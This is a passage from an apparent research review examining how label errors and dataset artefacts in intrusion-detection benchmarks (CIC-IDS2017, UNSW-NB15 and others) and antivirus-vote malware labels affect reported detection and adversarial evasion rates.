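If the errors in CIC-IDS2017 inflate evasion rates, an attack should succeed less often on the corrected data. The most direct test of this so far is *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which ran the same attack on both versions. The attack evaded ordinary detectors almost every time on both.

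They used the traffic from Tuesday and Wednesday, when the institute ran its password-guessing and denial-of-service attacks. By their count, the original version has 872,105 benign and 266,507 malicious flows for those two days, and the corrected version has 638,432 benign and 106,538 malicious. They trained on 70% of each version and tested on the rest.

All four detectors are ensembles of decision trees. One is a Random Forest, as in the earlier studies. XGBoost and LightGBM add trees one at a time, each reducing the errors of those before it. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so an analyst can see why it flagged a flow. Each detector received the same 24 features, nearly all about timing, such as the gaps between packets and a connection's idle periods.

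### How the attack works

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) introduces the attack, abbreviated A2PM, which works in feature space. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and can see its decisions but not its internals.

A2PM first records the lowest and highest value of each numerical feature within a class. It then adds or subtracts a random amount, by default 10% to 30% of that range, keeping the result within the range. If a flow still looks malicious, A2PM makes further changes on top of the earlier ones. The 2024 benchmark allowed up to 15 rounds, on the grounds that more requests might alert the network's operators.

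These steps can be large. If the total time between a client's packets ranges from 0 to 120 seconds within a class, a single step is 12 to 36 seconds, even for a connection that lasted one second.

A2PM learns its ranges from labelled flows, so label errors can also change the attack. One long benign flow mislabelled as malicious could widen the range and allow bigger steps. In *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023), whose method the benchmark follows, A2PM learned the ranges from the test set.

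### Near-total evasion on both versions

The table gives the results in percent. "Hardened" detectors used adversarial training, a defence that adds an altered copy of every malicious flow to the training data. The false-positive rate is the same before and after the attack because A2PM altered only malicious flows.

| Data | Detector | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after | False-positive rate |
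|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random Forest | 88.59 | 0.01 | 90.74 | 0.03 | 2.76 |
| Original | XGBoost | 88.94 | 0.03 | 90.73 | 0.36 | 2.78 |
| Original | LightGBM | 88.09 | 0.05 | 90.12 | 0.57 | 2.95 |
| Original | EBM | 87.86 | 0.01 | 90.43 | 0.08 | 2.84 |
| Corrected | Random Forest | 99.92 | 0.01 | 99.81 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Corrected | XGBoost | 99.94 | 0.01 | 99.89 | 2.59 | 0.06 |
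| Corrected | LightGBM | 99.79 | 0.03 | 99.63 | 7.36 | 0.20 |
| Corrected | EBM | 99.84 | 0.11 | 99.76 | 31.48 | 0.14 |
| Original | Random Forest, hardened | 74.30 | 74.12 | 99.20 | 99.19 | 0.18 |
| Original | XGBoost, hardened | 78.07 | 76.50 | 98.93 | 98.91 | 0.26 |
| Original | LightGBM, hardened | 76.01 | 73.05 | 98.93 | 98.89 | 0.25 |
| Original | EBM, hardened | 77.31 | 60.08 | 98.43 | 97.96 | 0.38 |
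| Corrected | Random Forest, hardened | 99.20 | 99.08 | 99.88 | 99.88 | 0.06 |
| Corrected | XGBoost, hardened | 99.89 | 99.64 | 99.90 | 99.90 | 0.05 |
| Corrected | LightGBM, hardened | 99.54 | 86.10 | 99.67 | 99.61 | 0.19 |
| Corrected | EBM, hardened | 99.71 | 95.02 | 99.74 | 99.72 | 0.15 |

Vitorino and colleagues summarise the results mainly with the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. On the original data, the ordinary detectors' F1-score fell from over 89% to under 0.1%. They describe the decline on the corrected data as slightly smaller and single out the EBM, which kept a precision of over 31%.

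Recall measures evasion, since subtracting recall after the attack from 100% gives the evasion rate over all samples. Precision also depends on the number of false alarms, which the attack does not change. The EBM trained on the original data raised false alarms on 2.84% of benign flows, and these far outnumbered the few attacks it still caught. The EBM trained on the corrected data raised false alarms on only 0.14% of benign flows, so a similarly small number of detected attacks made up a much larger share of its alarms, even though it still missed 99.89% of the altered attacks.

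Recall after the attack did not differ consistently between the original and corrected data. On the corrected data, it was slightly higher for the EBM, slightly lower for XGBoost and LightGBM, and the same for Random Forest.

Wrong test labels can't explain the near-total evasion on the original data. After the attack, each detector trained on that data still flagged at most 0.06% of the flows it had flagged before. The 2021 repair shrank the attack classes for these two days by roughly a third. Even if a third of the flagged flows were mislabeled, more than 99.9% of the real attacks among them would have evaded detection. Detectors trained on the corrected data were just as easy to evade, which suggests that wrong training labels don't explain the result either.

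This doesn't rule out a smaller effect of label errors under a weaker attack, because an attack that succeeds 99.9% of the time leaves almost no room for evasion rates to differ between the two versions of the data.

### Where the corrected data seem to help

The hardened detectors leave more room for a difference between the original and corrected data. Their evasion rate was much lower on the corrected data when the count included flows that the detector had already missed before the attack, but most of that reduction disappears when those flows are excluded. The table shows both evasion rates, calculated from the recall figures with the conversion given earlier.

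| Hardened detector | Original, over all flows | Corrected, over all flows | Original, over detected flows | Corrected, over detected flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 25.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| XGBoost | 23.5% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| LightGBM | 27.0% | 13.9% | 3.9% | 13.5% |
| EBM | 39.9% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 4.7% |

On the original data, the hardened Random Forest already missed 25.7% of the malicious flows before the attack, which added only 0.2 percentage points. The corrections mostly improved this detector's detection of unaltered flows, so a researcher who reported evasion over all flows would wrongly conclude that they had made it far harder to evade. LightGBM's evasion rate over detected flows was higher on the corrected data. Only the EBM's evasion rate fell by a large amount on both measures.

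All these rates are probably optimistic, because the altered training flows came from the same method as the attack.

Adversarial training also lowered recall before the attack, from about 88% to between 74% and 78% on the original data, but by less than one percentage point on the corrected data. Paleka and Sanyal cite earlier work which found that adversarially trained models tend not to memorise wrong labels. If that applies here, the hardened detectors may have stopped flagging harmless flows labelled as attacks, which would lower recall measured against the wrong labels. The false-positive rate also fell, as one would expect. But the earlier work didn't study tree ensembles on network traffic, and nobody has checked which flows these detectors stopped flagging.

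### More evasion on the corrected data

A follow-up, *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection* (Vitorino, Silva and colleagues, 2024), repeated the comparison with 26 features chosen separately for each version of the dataset. This time the attack succeeded more often on the corrected data against all four ordinary detectors. The evasion rate over detected flows rose from 53% to 99% for Random Forest, from 92% to 95% for XGBoost, from 66% to 87% for LightGBM and from 87% to 91% for the EBM.

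The features differed as well as the labels, so the results don't show that correct labels make evasion easier. The two lists share 21 features. Only the list for the original data includes the destination port, which A2PM had to leave unchanged in the 2022 experiments. If the same rule applied here, the detectors trained on the original data could use a feature that the attacker couldn't alter. That list also includes the size of packet headers, one of the features that had helped earlier models recognise the leftover fragments of connections.

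Vitorino and colleagues also doubt that the corrected data are realistic. They argue that nearly perfect detection may mean that the corrections removed some variations of the attacks. They may be partly right, since relabelling empty connections as benign makes the attack classes more uniform. But the corrections also make detection easier for a legitimate reason, because detectors no longer have to classify failed connections as attacks.

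### What changed besides the labels

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels, because the corrections also rebuilt the flows and changed the size of each class. The ordinary detectors' false-alarm rates also differed, at about 2.8% on the original data and at most 0.2% on the corrected data. A detector that raises fewer false alarms is generally easier to evade, so this difference could hide a benefit from better labels. The ranges A2PM uses may also have changed.

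It is unclear exactly what corrected data the benchmark used. Vitorino and colleagues cite the corrections by Lanvin and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, but do not specify which they used or how they treated the Attempted flows. Their class sizes imply that 14% of the test flows were malicious, but the reported accuracies fit only if the share was about 36%. The accuracies match almost exactly if the reported 106,538 malicious flows are those in the test set alone. The whole dataset would then have about 355,000 malicious flows, roughly twice as many as the 2021 correction has for the same days.

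The error doesn't affect the comparison of evasion rates, because recall depends only on the malicious flows and the false-positive rate only on the benign ones. Precision depends on the ratio of malicious to benign flows, which is another reason not to rely on it here.

### Near-zero evasion on the same traffic

Zaro attacked detectors trained on corrected CIC-IDS2017 data and got almost the opposite result. The preprint tests a Random Forest, XGBoost and two neural networks (a small convolutional network and a transformer designed for tables). Zaro also measured how well each detector recognises an unfamiliar family of attacks by leaving out one of six families at a time, retraining the detector and testing it on the missing family.

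| Detector | Detection after the strongest bounded attack | Average detection of an unseen family |
|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The evasion rates were therefore between 0.3% and 9.1%. The choice of denominator hardly affects them, because the detectors caught at least 99.9% of the flows before the attack.

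Detectors with low evasion rates could still miss attack families that were absent from training. XGBoost resisted evasion as well as Random Forest did, but when password-guessing flows were left out of training, it detected only 4% of them, compared with 57% for Random Forest. All four detectors caught unseen distributed denial-of-service attacks, probably because these resemble the other denial-of-service attacks in the training data. Results for other families could depend on which flows the training sample included. For example, Random Forest detected 81% to 85% of unseen port scans in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three.

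Zaro never ran the attacks on the original data, so the preprint doesn't show whether the corrections lowered evasion. Zaro removed 28 flows with contradictory labels, which were too few to explain the low evasion rates.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies attacked Random Forest and XGBoost detectors trained on corrected versions of the same recorded traffic. One found that the detectors still caught almost none of the attacked flows, and the other found that they caught 99.7%, but the experiments differ in several ways.

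| | Vitorino and colleagues | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 24, nearly all timing | 82 of many kinds |
| What the attacker can change | All 24, including the server's timing | 42, with the server's responses and connection flags fixed |
| Size of the changes | By default 10% to 30% of a feature's range per step, for up to 15 steps | At most roughly a doubling of a typical feature |
| Search | Random steps, guided by the detector's decisions | Several methods, including exact search against the tree ensembles |
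| False-positive rate | 0.06% to 0.20% (ordinary detectors) | About 1% |

Search quality can't explain the gap, because Zaro's search was more thorough. In each run, Zaro used a solver on up to 200 flows per family to look for any permitted change that would get a flow past the tree ensembles. Detection was at least 99.8%, even counting every undecided case as an evasion, so a better attack limited to the same changes would have found almost no evasions among these flows.

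The difference in false-positive rates probably contributes, because Zaro's looser threshold makes evasion harder. But it can't be the main reason either, since the ordinary detectors on the original data had even more false alarms than Zaro's, and A2PM evaded them just as easily.

That leaves the features and the size of the changes. Zaro suggests that the tree ensembles may rely on server responses and connection flags, which the attacker couldn't alter, but hasn't verified this. A detector that uses only timing has no such features. Still, extra features alone are not enough to prevent evasion. In the 2022 experiments by Vitorino and colleagues, the detectors had 83 features from the original data, and A2PM still drove detection very low after 50 rounds. It could change every numerical feature by large amounts.

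When Zaro raised the limit so that a typical feature could change fivefold, the convolutional network's detection rate fell from 90.9% to 18.7%. The tree ensembles' rate stayed above 99%, which suggests that, for them, which features the attacker can change matters more than how much they can change. Running A2PM against Zaro's detectors, or applying Zaro's limits to detectors that use only the 24 timing features, could test this.

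Neither attack guarantees realistic traffic. In the one altered flow that the 2022 paper prints in detail, the packet rate implies about five packets, but the average gap between packets implies about seven.

### An experiment that changes only the labels

No intrusion-detection study seems to have changed only the labels while keeping the flows and the attack the same. Lanvin and colleagues measured how their corrections affected detection, not evasion. Vitorino and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Catillo and colleagues attacked tree ensembles using corrected data and found them fragile, but the flows in that data had again changed along with the labels. The closest evidence on labels alone is still Paleka and Sanyal's work on images.

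The experiment would not need any new data:

1. Take the rebuilt flows and give each one two labels, one from the institute's rule based on addresses and times and the other from the corrections. The labelling scripts that Liu and colleagues released could be a starting point.
2. Train one detector on each set of labels, with the same features, settings and division into training and test data. Keep identical flows on the same side of that division. Deleting flows with contradictory labels, as Zaro did, would remove some of the errors under study.
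3. Set both detectors to the same false-positive rate, using only flows that both sets of labels call benign. Otherwise the labels would also change the threshold.
4. Attack every test flow that either set calls malicious, and record whether each detector flagged it before and after. The limits on the attack must not depend on the labels, which rules out A2PM's usual way of setting its ranges.
5. Score the results for each detector with both sets of labels.

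Running the attack once on each detector is then enough to cover the four combinations of training and test labels described earlier. It would also help to report separately on the flows that are labeled malicious in both sets and were flagged by both detectors, because this compares the detectors on the same undisputed attacks.

The attack should have a moderate success rate. The tree ensembles in Zaro's study almost never failed to detect the attack and those in the benchmark almost always did, so little could be learned from either setting. Zaro's convolutional network would be more useful, since its evasion rate rose from 9% to 81% as the limit on changes increased.

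A third detector, trained on the corrected labels with the same number of random errors added to each class, would show whether the kind of error matters as well as the number. Paleka and Sanyal prove that, for classifiers that fit every training label, random errors can be almost as harmful as errors an attacker chooses, given slightly more data and slightly larger changes to the inputs. If the institute's errors did much less damage than random ones, that would match what Paleka and Sanyal found for human mistakes in labelling images.

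The comparison would need to report results by attack type. In the 2021 correction, Attempted flows make up 2% of the flows labeled as attacks under the old rule, so rescoring them could change the overall evasion rate by only about two percentage points. They make up 67% of the botnet flows, where rescoring could make a very large difference.

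## Other intrusion datasets: artefacts that predict the label

An intrusion dataset can mislead even if every label is right. Suppose all the attacks in a dataset come from Linux machines and all the harmless traffic comes from Windows machines. A detector can then score perfectly by recognising Linux. The operating system is an artefact, something that predicts the label only because of how the builders produced the data. The leftover fragments of TCP connections in CIC-IDS2017 were artefacts too, and other datasets have many more. An evasion rate measured on such data may depend mainly on whether the experiment lets the attacker change the artefact.

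### DARPA, KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD

In the late 1990s MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated a network under attack for the US defence research agency DARPA. KDD Cup 99, a table of connection records made for a data-mining competition, was built from that simulated traffic. Critics soon questioned the DARPA evaluations, and in 2003 Mahoney and Chan warned that artefacts of the simulation could help a detector recognise attacks. In 2009 Tavallaee and colleagues published a detailed critique of KDD Cup 99. A revision, NSL-KDD, removed its many duplicate records but still used the same simulated traffic.

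Early studies of evasion attacks on network detectors often used NSL-KDD. As late as 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues tested a new attack on it and on the newer UNSW-NB15 dataset. In *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (2023), Catillo, Pecchia and Villano call KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD outdated and complain that researchers still use them heavily.

### Six design faults in seven datasets

The most thorough audit of the newer datasets is *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, by Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024). They examined seven datasets, including CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, mostly in the original releases because most published research relies on those. For each of more than 65 attack classes, they grouped flows with similar byte counts and the same destination port, then looked up an example from each group in the recorded packets. They found six kinds of fault.

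Only two of the six are about labels. One is plainly wrong labels, and the other is unclear ground truth, where an attack class includes traffic with no obvious connection to the attack, such as an attacking machine's routine address lookups.

The other four can occur even if the labels are right. Highly dependent features are artefacts, as defined above. Poor data diversity means that an attack class repeats nearly the same flow many times, usually because the builders ran one tool with one configuration. In a traffic collapse, the attack fails, for example because the target port is closed, and the remaining flows are almost identical. Artificial diversity is variation caused by network problems, such as lost packets, which makes a simple class look more complicated than it is.

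Flood and colleagues also devised quick tests for these faults. All but the last need only the table of flow features:

- For dependent features, train a Random Forest on one feature at a time to separate an attack class from benign traffic, and record the best F1-score.
- For wrong labels, calculate the share of flows whose label disagrees with most of their four nearest neighbours.
- For unclear ground truth, calculate the share of flows sent to any of 14 ports that background services use.
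- For poor diversity, sort the flows of a class into clusters and measure the average similarity of about 100 random pairs from each. For traffic collapse, find the cluster with the largest share of nearly identical pairs.
- For artificial diversity, check how often machines had to resend packets.

The tests can raise false alarms. A correctly labelled flow may have neighbours from another class because the attack resembles normal traffic. The port test wrongly flagged about 20% on CTU-13, a botnet dataset whose malicious traffic includes address lookups.

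### Detection from a single feature

The table counts the attack classes that a Random Forest could separate from benign traffic using a single feature, according to the scores Flood and colleagues report. It omits three classes without a score.

| Dataset | Classes scored | Best single feature reaches 0.95 | Reaches 1.00 | One fault that the audit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 12 | 9 | 3 | All DoS attacks target one web page |
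| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 14 | 10 | 6 | Whole stages of the infiltration attack have benign labels |
| ISCX 2012 | 5 | 1 | 0 | A supposed Slowloris attack consists of ordinary page requests |
| UNSW-NB15 | 9 | 2 | 1 | The "Generic" attack class is mostly address lookups |
| TON_IoT | 9 | 7 | 1 | 55% of the working DoS flows are address lookups |
| Bot-IoT | 4 | 4 | 1 | Over 34% of TCP packets are repeats, against at most 3% normally |
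| CTU-13 | 12 | 5 | 4 | Some operating-system updates have an adware label |

A single feature is enough to reach an F1-score of at least 0.95 in 38 of 65 classes, and 16 of those reach 1.00 when rounded to two decimals. One further CTU-13 class has a printed score of zero, which is probably an error because the same class scores 1.00 against the dataset's other background traffic.

A high score from one feature doesn't prove it is an artefact, because a flood of requests really does differ from ordinary browsing in volume. But Flood and colleagues inspected the features behind the high scores and found few connections to how the attacks work. They also ran the test on 12 collections of mostly real-world data from other fields, and only one scored 0.95 or higher.

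The clearest case is DoS Hulk, an attack that appears in both CIC datasets. In the 2018 data, a detector can recognise it almost perfectly from the initial TCP window size, which limits how much data the other side may send before waiting for a reply. In the 2017 data, a detector trained on that feature alone doesn't classify a single Hulk flow correctly. If the window size reflected how Hulk works, it should help identify the attack in both datasets.

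Time can also predict the label in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, because its builders ran each attack within a short period. Flood and colleagues reran CADE, a system that looks for kinds of traffic missing from its training data, on this dataset. CADE's inputs included the time of each flow. The table gives its F1-scores on the original data and on the version corrected by Liu and colleagues.

| Attack left out of training | Original, with time | Original, without time | Corrected, with time | Corrected, without time |
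|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing (SSH) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the corrected data, CADE detected two of the three attacks as easily without the time as with it. Flood and colleagues conclude that performance was severely worse in every setup except the original one, but that is true only of password guessing. CADE seems to have needed the time mainly where the data were faulty. This may be because a label assigned by time window can be predicted from the time even when the label is wrong. But the corrections also changed the flow features, so the labels may not be the whole explanation.

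### What a high score is worth

Near-perfect results on these datasets are common, but Catillo and colleagues argue that they are poor evidence of performance on real networks. Their paper reports no new experiments, but several of its points are easy to check. If a test network has only one attacker, a detector that sees IP addresses can simply learn that address. They also cite earlier work in which a classifier with a single rule did fairly well on many academic datasets. Another study, their own, found that the DoS attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and four other captures hardly affect a well-configured web server, so a detector can score nearly perfectly on attacks that would have done little damage.

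They also give a made-up example of 10,000 attack flows, of which 9,900 belong to type A and 50 each to types B and C. A detector that catches every A and nothing else has a detection rate of 99%. A detector that catches 9,800 of A and all of B and C has the same rate, though most operators would prefer the second. Evasion rates have the same weakness. An attack that disguises every B and C flow but no A flow has an overall evasion rate of only 1%.

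A high score can also hide how easy the task was. LUCID, a neural network for detecting DoS attacks, takes ten features from each of a flow's first packets. In CIC-IDS2017, the DoS attacks all request the same page, so nearly all the replies have the same size, which no benign flow has. Flood and colleagues replaced LUCID's input with three totals per flow and its network with a Random Forest. The detection rate was 99.85%, compared with 99.88% for LUCID. Most of the errors were failed connections, and without those the simple detector made no mistakes. By keeping the scores just below 100%, the failed connections made the task look hard enough to justify a complex model.

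Testing on a second dataset is a better check. In *Transferability of machine learning models learned from public intrusion detection datasets*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2022) trained detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on separate traffic with the same mixture of DoS attacks plus some variants. They concluded that perfect scores on the public dataset may not carry over, even to data this similar.

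### How often published papers have these problems

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper, and they found at least three of the pitfalls in every one. Inaccurate labels were clearly present in 10% of the papers and artefacts in 20%. Unrepresentative data (60%) and training with information that would not be available in practice (57%) were more common.

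Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used the seven datasets, and the results are much less reassuring than the 10%. By their published ratings, 33 of the papers accepted the labels without question, and 28 didn't use expert knowledge to check whether the detector's most important features were related to the attack.

The two reviews used different standards. Arp and colleagues counted a pitfall only if the paper, its data or its code showed it, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Flood and colleagues counted a missing check against a paper. Only four of the 30 papers Arp and colleagues reviewed were about network intrusion, while every paper Flood and colleagues reviewed used data with known faults. Flood and colleagues' review is probably the better guide for intrusion detection.

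Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels by hand, at least for false alarms or a random sample. They also warn against removing samples with uncertain labels from the test data, because this makes the test easier than real use. This counts against leaving out the Attempted flows of CIC-IDS2017, the option favoured in the discussion of that dataset. The cases differ somewhat, since researchers know what the Attempted flows contain and disagree only about what to call them. Reporting results for these flows separately would avoid the problem.

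Moving to a newer dataset may not help. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets*, many recent ones remain largely unknown and unanalysed.

### How one feature can decide an evasion rate

Every internet packet carries a time-to-live (TTL) value, which the sending machine's operating system sets and each router on the way reduces by one. If every attack packet in a training set arrived with a TTL of 62 and every benign packet with 126, a detector could learn to flag packets with a TTL of 62.

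If the experiment lets the attacker change the TTL, that one edit gets every attack past the detector, and the evasion rate is 100%. The same detector and attacks give an evasion rate of zero if the experiment holds the TTL fixed, even when the attacker can change everything else.

On another network, attackers and ordinary users may have the same kind of machine at the same distance, so all their packets arrive with the same TTL. If that TTL is 126, the detector misses every attack, even when no one tries to evade it. If it is 62, the detector flags every connection, including the harmless ones. The operator could not have predicted either outcome from the two evasion rates.

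Flood and colleagues report that the TTL and protocol features alone separate attacks from benign traffic in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy. The TTL values seem to reveal operating systems, and the attacked machines had a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received benign traffic.

Sheatsley and colleagues had tested their white-box attack, AJSMA, on this dataset and one other. AJSMA changes a flow's features within rules meant to keep the flow valid. Flood and colleagues compared it with a crude edit that needs no access to the model. The edit, which AJSMA's rules permit, gave every attack flow benign TTL values and changed its protocol to UDP and its timing features to match.

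| Target | Evasion with AJSMA | Evasion with the crude edit |
|---|---|---|
| The neural network whose internals the attack used | 100% | 100% |
| Other neural networks | 79.0% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 16.6% | 100% |

The comparison doesn't specify a denominator, which could affect the 16.6% but not the 100%. Flood and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the original evaluation exactly. Even so, a reader who saw only the 16.6% might conclude that decision trees resist evasion on this dataset, when changing a few features defeats them every time.

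The 100% is no better as a measure of how well a detector could recognise these attacks. When a few features are almost enough to classify the training data, training does little to make a model learn others, so the model may have no other features to use once those few change. It is also unclear whether an attack converted from TCP to UDP would still work.

The opposite error is harder to demonstrate. Zaro's tree ensembles are a possible example, since they may have resisted evasion by relying on features the attacker couldn't alter. If those features are artefacts, relying on them could also explain why XGBoost detected unfamiliar attack families poorly.

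An experiment can reduce the ambiguity by reporting three evasion rates: one with the suspect feature open to change, one with it fixed, and one for a detector retrained without it. Only the third measures how well the remaining features hold up. Even that rate doesn't show how the detector would do on another network, and the remaining features may include artefacts that nobody has noticed. Flood and colleagues suggest looking for such artefacts by making random changes to feature values. On ISCX 2012, a web-attack detector's nearly perfect score fell quickly under small random changes to two byte counts. They take this as a sign that the detector had learned a shortcut, so an easy evasion may point to a fault in the dataset.

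### Whether a flawed benchmark can still rank methods

Researchers could accept that these flaws may inflate absolute scores and still defend a shared benchmark by arguing that the flaws are the same for every method, so the better method should still score higher. This defence matters because many papers mainly aim to show that a new method outperforms earlier ones, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for network intrusion detection.

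An experiment on Android malware gives the defence some support. Arp and colleagues trained two detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS, on benign apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese app markets. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address of Google's store. When the malware also came from that store, DREBIN's detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6% and OPSEQS's from 88.3% to 73.4%. The original data had made both detectors look better than they were, but DREBIN had the higher detection rate in both tests.

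Two detectors are a small sample, though, and other comparisons went differently. Singla and colleagues designed a method for adapting a detector to a new kind of attack from a few examples. When Flood and colleagues repeated the experiment on UNSW-NB15, the method's accuracy was 88.0%, against 84.8% for an ordinary neural network trained for a long time. They then removed flows that appeared in several attack classes, along with suspiciously predictive features such as the TTL. The new method lost its advantage, falling to 83.5% while the ordinary network fell only to 84.4%, though this final gap is small.

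Arp and colleagues found another reversal with Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from 13 small neural networks. Its test data record the Mirai malware spreading through a network of three computers and nine smart devices. The number of packets jumps when the attack begins, and the normal traffic seems to stop. A simple rule that counts packets in a ten-second window caught 99.6% of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while Kitsune caught 88.2%. The rule did better because the attack is so conspicuous in this benchmark, and Arp and colleagues don't claim that counting packets is a better way to protect a network.

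Rankings also become uninformative when every score is near the maximum. On UNSW-NB15, an edit already succeeds every time, so no attack can do better, and the dataset can't be used to test whether AJSMA is better than a rival. Researchers who find different faults also remove different flows, so they no longer share a benchmark.

The two studies by Vitorino and colleagues show how four detectors rank by evasion rate on the original and corrected CIC-IDS2017 data. Among the hardened detectors in the first study, Random Forest and XGBoost were the hardest to evade on both versions, while the other two swapped places. Among the ordinary detectors in the second study, where the features also changed, Random Forest was the hardest to evade on the original data but the easiest on the corrected data, so a paper that ranked the four only on the original data would have recommended it.

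Flaws in a dataset cancel out when methods are compared only if the methods depend on them about equally, and a ranking alone can't show whether they do. A simple check is to include a trivial method, such as a rule on one feature or an attack that edits only the most predictive features. If the trivial method matches or beats the best of the others, the benchmark results don't support a claim that the more complex method is better.

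## Malware labels taken from antivirus votes

Malware datasets usually take their labels from antivirus verdicts because strangers wrote the files, whereas the builders of an intrusion dataset know which attacks they launched. Researchers therefore train and evaluate new malware detectors against the verdicts of existing ones.

### From scan to label

A file usually gets its label in these steps:

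1. Someone submits the file to VirusTotal, where about 70 antivirus engines scan it. They look for signatures of known malware, apply general rules or use machine learning.
2. The dataset's builders count the engines that call the file malicious.
3. If the count is zero, they label the file benign.
4. If the count reaches a chosen threshold, they label the file malware.
5. If the count lies in between, the file is greyware, and they usually discard it.

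The date of the scan matters too, because a later scan may produce a different count.

There is no standard threshold for how many antivirus engines must flag an app before it is labeled malware. *LAMDA* uses 4. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2022) uses 7, chosen as the midpoint between the 4 and 10 used in two earlier studies. APIGraph, another Android dataset, uses 15. An app that five engines flag is therefore malware in *LAMDA* and greyware in the other two datasets.

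Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that a threshold of 4 excludes more than 56% of the flagged apps in AndroZoo as greyware. AndroZoo is a repository of over 25 million Android apps that many researchers use to build their datasets.

The number of votes also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Some antivirus companies share data with each other or license another company's engine, so ten votes may come from far fewer separate judgements.

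### Verdicts that change

In a study published in 2020, Zhu and colleagues recorded daily VirusTotal verdicts on more than 14,000 files for a year to measure how stable the votes are. They found that a threshold makes labels more stable unless it is badly chosen. Salem and colleagues were less optimistic about fixed thresholds, arguing that a threshold that works now may not work later because VirusTotal keeps changing its set of engines. Their system, Maat, uses machine learning to turn scan reports into labels for Android apps.

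Molina-Coronado and colleagues tested how much this matters by rescanning their whole dataset, which contained 9,600 apps from 2012 to 2019 in each of the three classes. The original labels came from engine counts that AndroZoo had recorded earlier. The table shows the share of each original class that fell into each class after the new scan.

| Earlier label | Benign after rescan | Greyware after rescan | Malware after rescan |
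|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 89.2% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| Greyware | 27.2% | 44.6% | 28.2% |
| Malware | 0.2% | 6.9% | 92.9% |

More than half of the greyware changed class, and it was about as likely to become benign as to become malware. By contrast, only 100 of the 19,200 apps in the other two classes switched between benign and malware. This is a good argument for discarding greyware, but it doesn't show that the remaining labels are right, because the engines may have been wrong both times.

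Rescanning also changes which apps a dataset contains. Under the new counts, 11,706 of the apps would qualify as malware, and 23% of those were greyware under the old ones. That share depends on the sample's equal class sizes, but two researchers who apply the same threshold to the same apps in different years can get quite different sets of malware.

*LAMDA* includes a similar comparison for its 369,906 malware apps. In the newer scans, 53% of the apps were flagged by more engines than before and 16% by fewer, and 0.8% now counted as benign. The changes varied widely by year. Among the apps from 2013, detections had risen by more than half for 78%, and almost none now counted as benign. Among those from 2017, 24% had lost more than half of their detections, and 5.2% now counted as benign. It isn't clear why 2017 was so different. Engines may have withdrawn false alarms, or VirusTotal may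 have dropped some of the engines that had raised them.

Because detection counts tend to rise as engines catch up, a fixed threshold is probably stricter for new malware than for old. Engines have had years to detect an app from 2013, but an equally harmful app from last month may still count as greyware. *LAMDA* reports that detections of apps from 2022 onward are concentrated at low counts, and suggests that malware has become more evasive or that engines have changed their criteria. Engines have also had less time to react to these apps, which could be part of the explanation.

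### How the threshold changes the malware class

In *LAMDA*, raising the threshold from 4 engines to 5 removes 12% of the malware apps, raising it to 7 removes 35%, and raising it to 10 removes 58%, which leaves 155,376. The 638,475 benign apps stay the same because the benign label always requires zero detections.

Such a large cut changed how well detectors scored in the study by Molina-Coronado and colleagues, who trained eight detectors on datasets with different thresholds. The table shows the detection rate, followed by the false-positive rate, for four of the better detectors, both in percent. The last column comes from their baseline experiment, which used a threshold of 7.

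| Detector | 1 engine | 2 engines | 4 engines | 6 engines | 7 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 73.1 / 22.7 | 86.0 / 11.3 | 91.4 / 13.1 | 92.3 / 6.2 | 95.3 / 4.3 |
| DroidDet | 75.2 / 23.6 | 87.3 / 15.3 | 90.4 / 17.4 | 93.0 / 8.3 | 93.6 / 8.8 |
| MaMaDroid | 75.6 / 19.9 | 87.9 / 13.6 | 92.3 / 18.7 | 89.5 / 7.6 | 93.0 / 8.5 |
| BasicBlocks | 73.1 / 18.4 | 86.9 / 11.2 | 90.4 / 13.4 | 91.6 / 8.3 | 82.3 / 9.7 |

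Molina-Coronado and colleagues conclude that a higher threshold makes malware detection easier. That is broadly right, although BasicBlocks has a lower detection rate at a threshold of 7 than at 2. The largest gain comes from requiring a second engine, which accounts for more than half of the total increase in DREBIN's detection rate.

The false-positive rates can be compared across thresholds because the definition of a benign app stays the same. If DREBIN raises fewer false alarms at a threshold of 7 than at 1, that is probably because the malware and benign apps in its training data are easier to tell apart. Many apps with a single detection presumably look like ordinary benign apps, so a detector trained to flag them will also flag ordinary benign apps.

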